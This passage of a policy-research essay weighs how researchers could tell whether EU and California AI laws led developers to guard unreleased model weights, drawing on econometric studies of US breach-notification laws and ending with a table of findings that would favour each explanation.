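Documents written before a decision are more reliable than blog posts written after it. If a security team had cited Article 55 in a June 2025 request for twenty engineers, that would be strong evidence that the law had an effect, especially if managers had refused a similar request a year earlier. Court cases and regulators' demands sometimes reveal such documents. Interviews with former staff are weaker evidence, since engineers often do not know which argument persuaded the people who approved the budget.

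### Unreleased weights and other secrets

SB 53 and the Code's Appendix 4 both specifically address unreleased weights, but the final Code leaves out research ideas. If a developer spent more on security because of the law, its protection of weights should have improved faster than its protection of research ideas. A company that feared espionage would have reason to improve both, because a rival can gain a great deal from a good training method.

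This design compares assets within one company, so differences between companies in size, wealth and culture don't affect the comparison. It also doesn't need a company that refused to take part or an unregulated competitor.

The public evidence leans towards general causes rather than the law. OpenAI's 2025 access limits protected ideas as well as weights, and the 2026 security drives at OpenAI and Anthropic covered much more than weights. OpenAI promised stronger protection specifically for weights that August, but it tied the promise to Astra's capabilities.

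At OpenAI, people with access to the company's code could see details of many projects, but the weights were not in the shared repository, so the weights seem to have been better guarded. This gap is not enough to show an effect of the law, because the White House commitments of 2023 also singled out unreleased weights, and it is easier to restrict access to files than to ideas. To suggest an effect, the gap would have to widen after August 2025, and ideally widen more at developers that the law binds.

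Even that comparison is weaker when one control protects several assets. When Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, it protected weights, code and data together. A researcher who saw protection improve for all three might conclude that the law had no effect, even if a duty concerning weights had prompted the block. Measures that protect only weights, such as hardware that decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment, would give a cleaner test.

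### How researchers measured breach-notification laws

Researchers have had far more data on breach notification laws. Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. Legislators hoped victims would protect themselves sooner and companies would invest in security to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing a breach.

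Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used the different times at which states adopted disclosure laws. At almost any moment, they could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. California's law took effect in 2003. Eight states followed in 2005, 19 in 2006, eight in 2007, six in 2008 and three in 2009, and five still had no law at the end of 2009.

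*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) gives a simple example of the method, which is called difference-in-differences. Between 2006 and 2007, identity theft reports fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado, which had adopted a notification law, and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico, which had not. If Colorado's rate would also have risen by 4.5 without the law, the law prevented about eight reports per 100,000 people. The estimate depends on this assumption, which economists call parallel trends.

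Romanosky and colleagues applied the idea to all 50 states over 16 half-year periods, giving 800 observations of reported identity theft. They controlled for fixed differences between states, shocks common to all states, income, unemployment, population, reports of other fraud and related credit laws. In a full working version of the study, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 to 9.8. The published estimate was 6.1 per cent.

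They also checked whether rising identity theft had caused the laws, which would have biased the comparison. States with more identity theft did not pass laws earlier or faster. Much of the timing was accidental, since legislatures have fixed sessions and deadlines, and a sponsor of California's law attributed its passage partly to a spelling error. This makes the comparison more credible, because such accidents are unrelated to how much identity theft a state had.

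Romanosky and colleagues' choice of outcome is relevant to studying the protection of model weights. They counted identity thefts, which victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission under the same system in every state. They did not use reported breaches because companies report more of them once a law requires it, so the law would seem to have increased breaches. They worried that the laws might also prompt more victims to complain, and checked this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft.

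Later work has made the result look less secure. Vaaler and Greenwood's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) extended the period to 2019. It also found a fall in identity theft between 2005 and 2010, but none over the whole 15 years, and it found no reduction in the number of breaches or records exposed. An earlier version of the original study had found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*

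Vaaler and Greenwood describe these results as precisely estimated zeros, but that is too strong for their estimate of the number of exposed records. Given its standard error, the laws could have cut that number by about 70 per cent or more than quadrupled it. Some of their breach data also came from states that began to publish breach reports during the period, although they tested whether this affected the results by analysing other sources separately. The fading of the early effect is the more serious challenge to the 2011 study.

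Kesari found that the effect of breach notification laws on identity theft depends on what the laws require. He used synthetic control, which compares each state with an average of states that had not yet passed such a law, weighted to match its earlier record. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced identity theft reports by about 10 per cent. Basic notification requirements reduced them by 3 to 5 per cent, while laws that also required companies to report low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by about 5 per cent.

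*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, a 2024 paper, also calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled". Kesari's encouraging result on regulators may not carry over to the European duty, which sends developers' security descriptions to the AI Office. Regulators help breach victims partly by investigating and recovering money, which has no close parallel when the stolen file is a model.

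### Why a dozen developers do not allow the same design

A staggered design needs some developers that a law does not yet bind. Article 55 began to apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk on the same day, and SB 53 followed five months later for many of the same companies. New York and Illinois will add their requirements in 2027, largely for developers already under a duty. Studying the later laws could show whether a third or fourth duty adds anything, but not how a company such as OpenAI would have protected its weights without any duty.

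Synthetic control does not solve this, because it would require a weighted average of unregulated companies whose protection of model weights had followed OpenAI's up to 2025. The companies most like OpenAI are Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the same laws apply to them.

Spillover would be a problem even if the dates differed. Kesari warns that a national company may respond to one state's law by improving its security everywhere, which would hide part of the law's effect when that state is compared with others. Spillover is almost unavoidable for weights because a stolen copy is equally useful wherever the thief took it, so a developer gains little by protecting only its European copies. Companies can more easily vary their documents between jurisdictions. Kesari cites research by Jens Frankenreiter, who found no sign that American firms extended their European privacy terms to American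 customers.

A comparison also needs an outcome to count, and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from any of the developers discussed here. The identity theft study used an average of nearly 240,000 reports a year, and researchers still disagree about an effect of roughly 6 per cent. Security could be the outcome instead, but someone would have to measure it in the same way at each company before and after the duty, and nobody did so before August 2025.

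Two parts of the European law can affect models or companies at different times. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a researcher could compare the protection of a model released in July 2025 with that of one the same company released in September. However, the two models probably sit in the same storage systems, and the older one loses value every month. Researchers could also use the Commission's requests for information. About 10 companies had to answer security questions in 2026, and if others receive requests later, changes after each request could show the effect of scrutiny. But the Commission presumably starts with the companies that worry it most, so the early group would differ from the late one.

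### Findings that would favour each explanation

No available study design can give a single estimate of the law's effect, so the most useful findings are those that one explanation predicts and most others do not.

| Finding | Explanation it would favour | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with no incident and no leap in capability tightens access to its weights near a legal date | Legal duty | An unpublished customer contract with a similar deadline |
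| Internal records show that several companies opened device registers and began six-monthly access reviews in August 2025 | Legal duty, through the Code | Companies may have formalised older routines |
| Weight security falls at several developers after a repeal, while their models keep improving | Legal duty | Another jurisdiction's duty may hold security up and hide the effect |
| Meta protects its unreleased weights as well as the signatories do | Article 55 itself, or a cause common to all; signing added little | Meta began to keep more of its weights private |
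| Signatories pull ahead of refusers that had equal security before August 2025 | The Code | Companies that already planned to improve were readier to sign |
| Developers that neither law binds improve as much as those they do | Any explanation other than legal duty | Smaller developers may expect to cross a threshold soon |
| Protection rises whenever tests show a capability named in the framework, before and after the legal dates | Own voluntary policy | More capable models also attract more thieves |
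| New controls match the terms of customer contracts, at companies that sell to businesses | Customers and competitors | Contracts may copy requirements from the law |
| Research ideas and source code gain as much protection as weights | Fear of theft | One control often protects all of them |
| Companies with an incident act within weeks, while others under the same duty do not | Incidents | Regulators may also press those companies harder |
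| Government contractors act after an official warning, whether or not they signed the Code | Other government pressure | The warning may reveal a threat that would have prompted action anyway |
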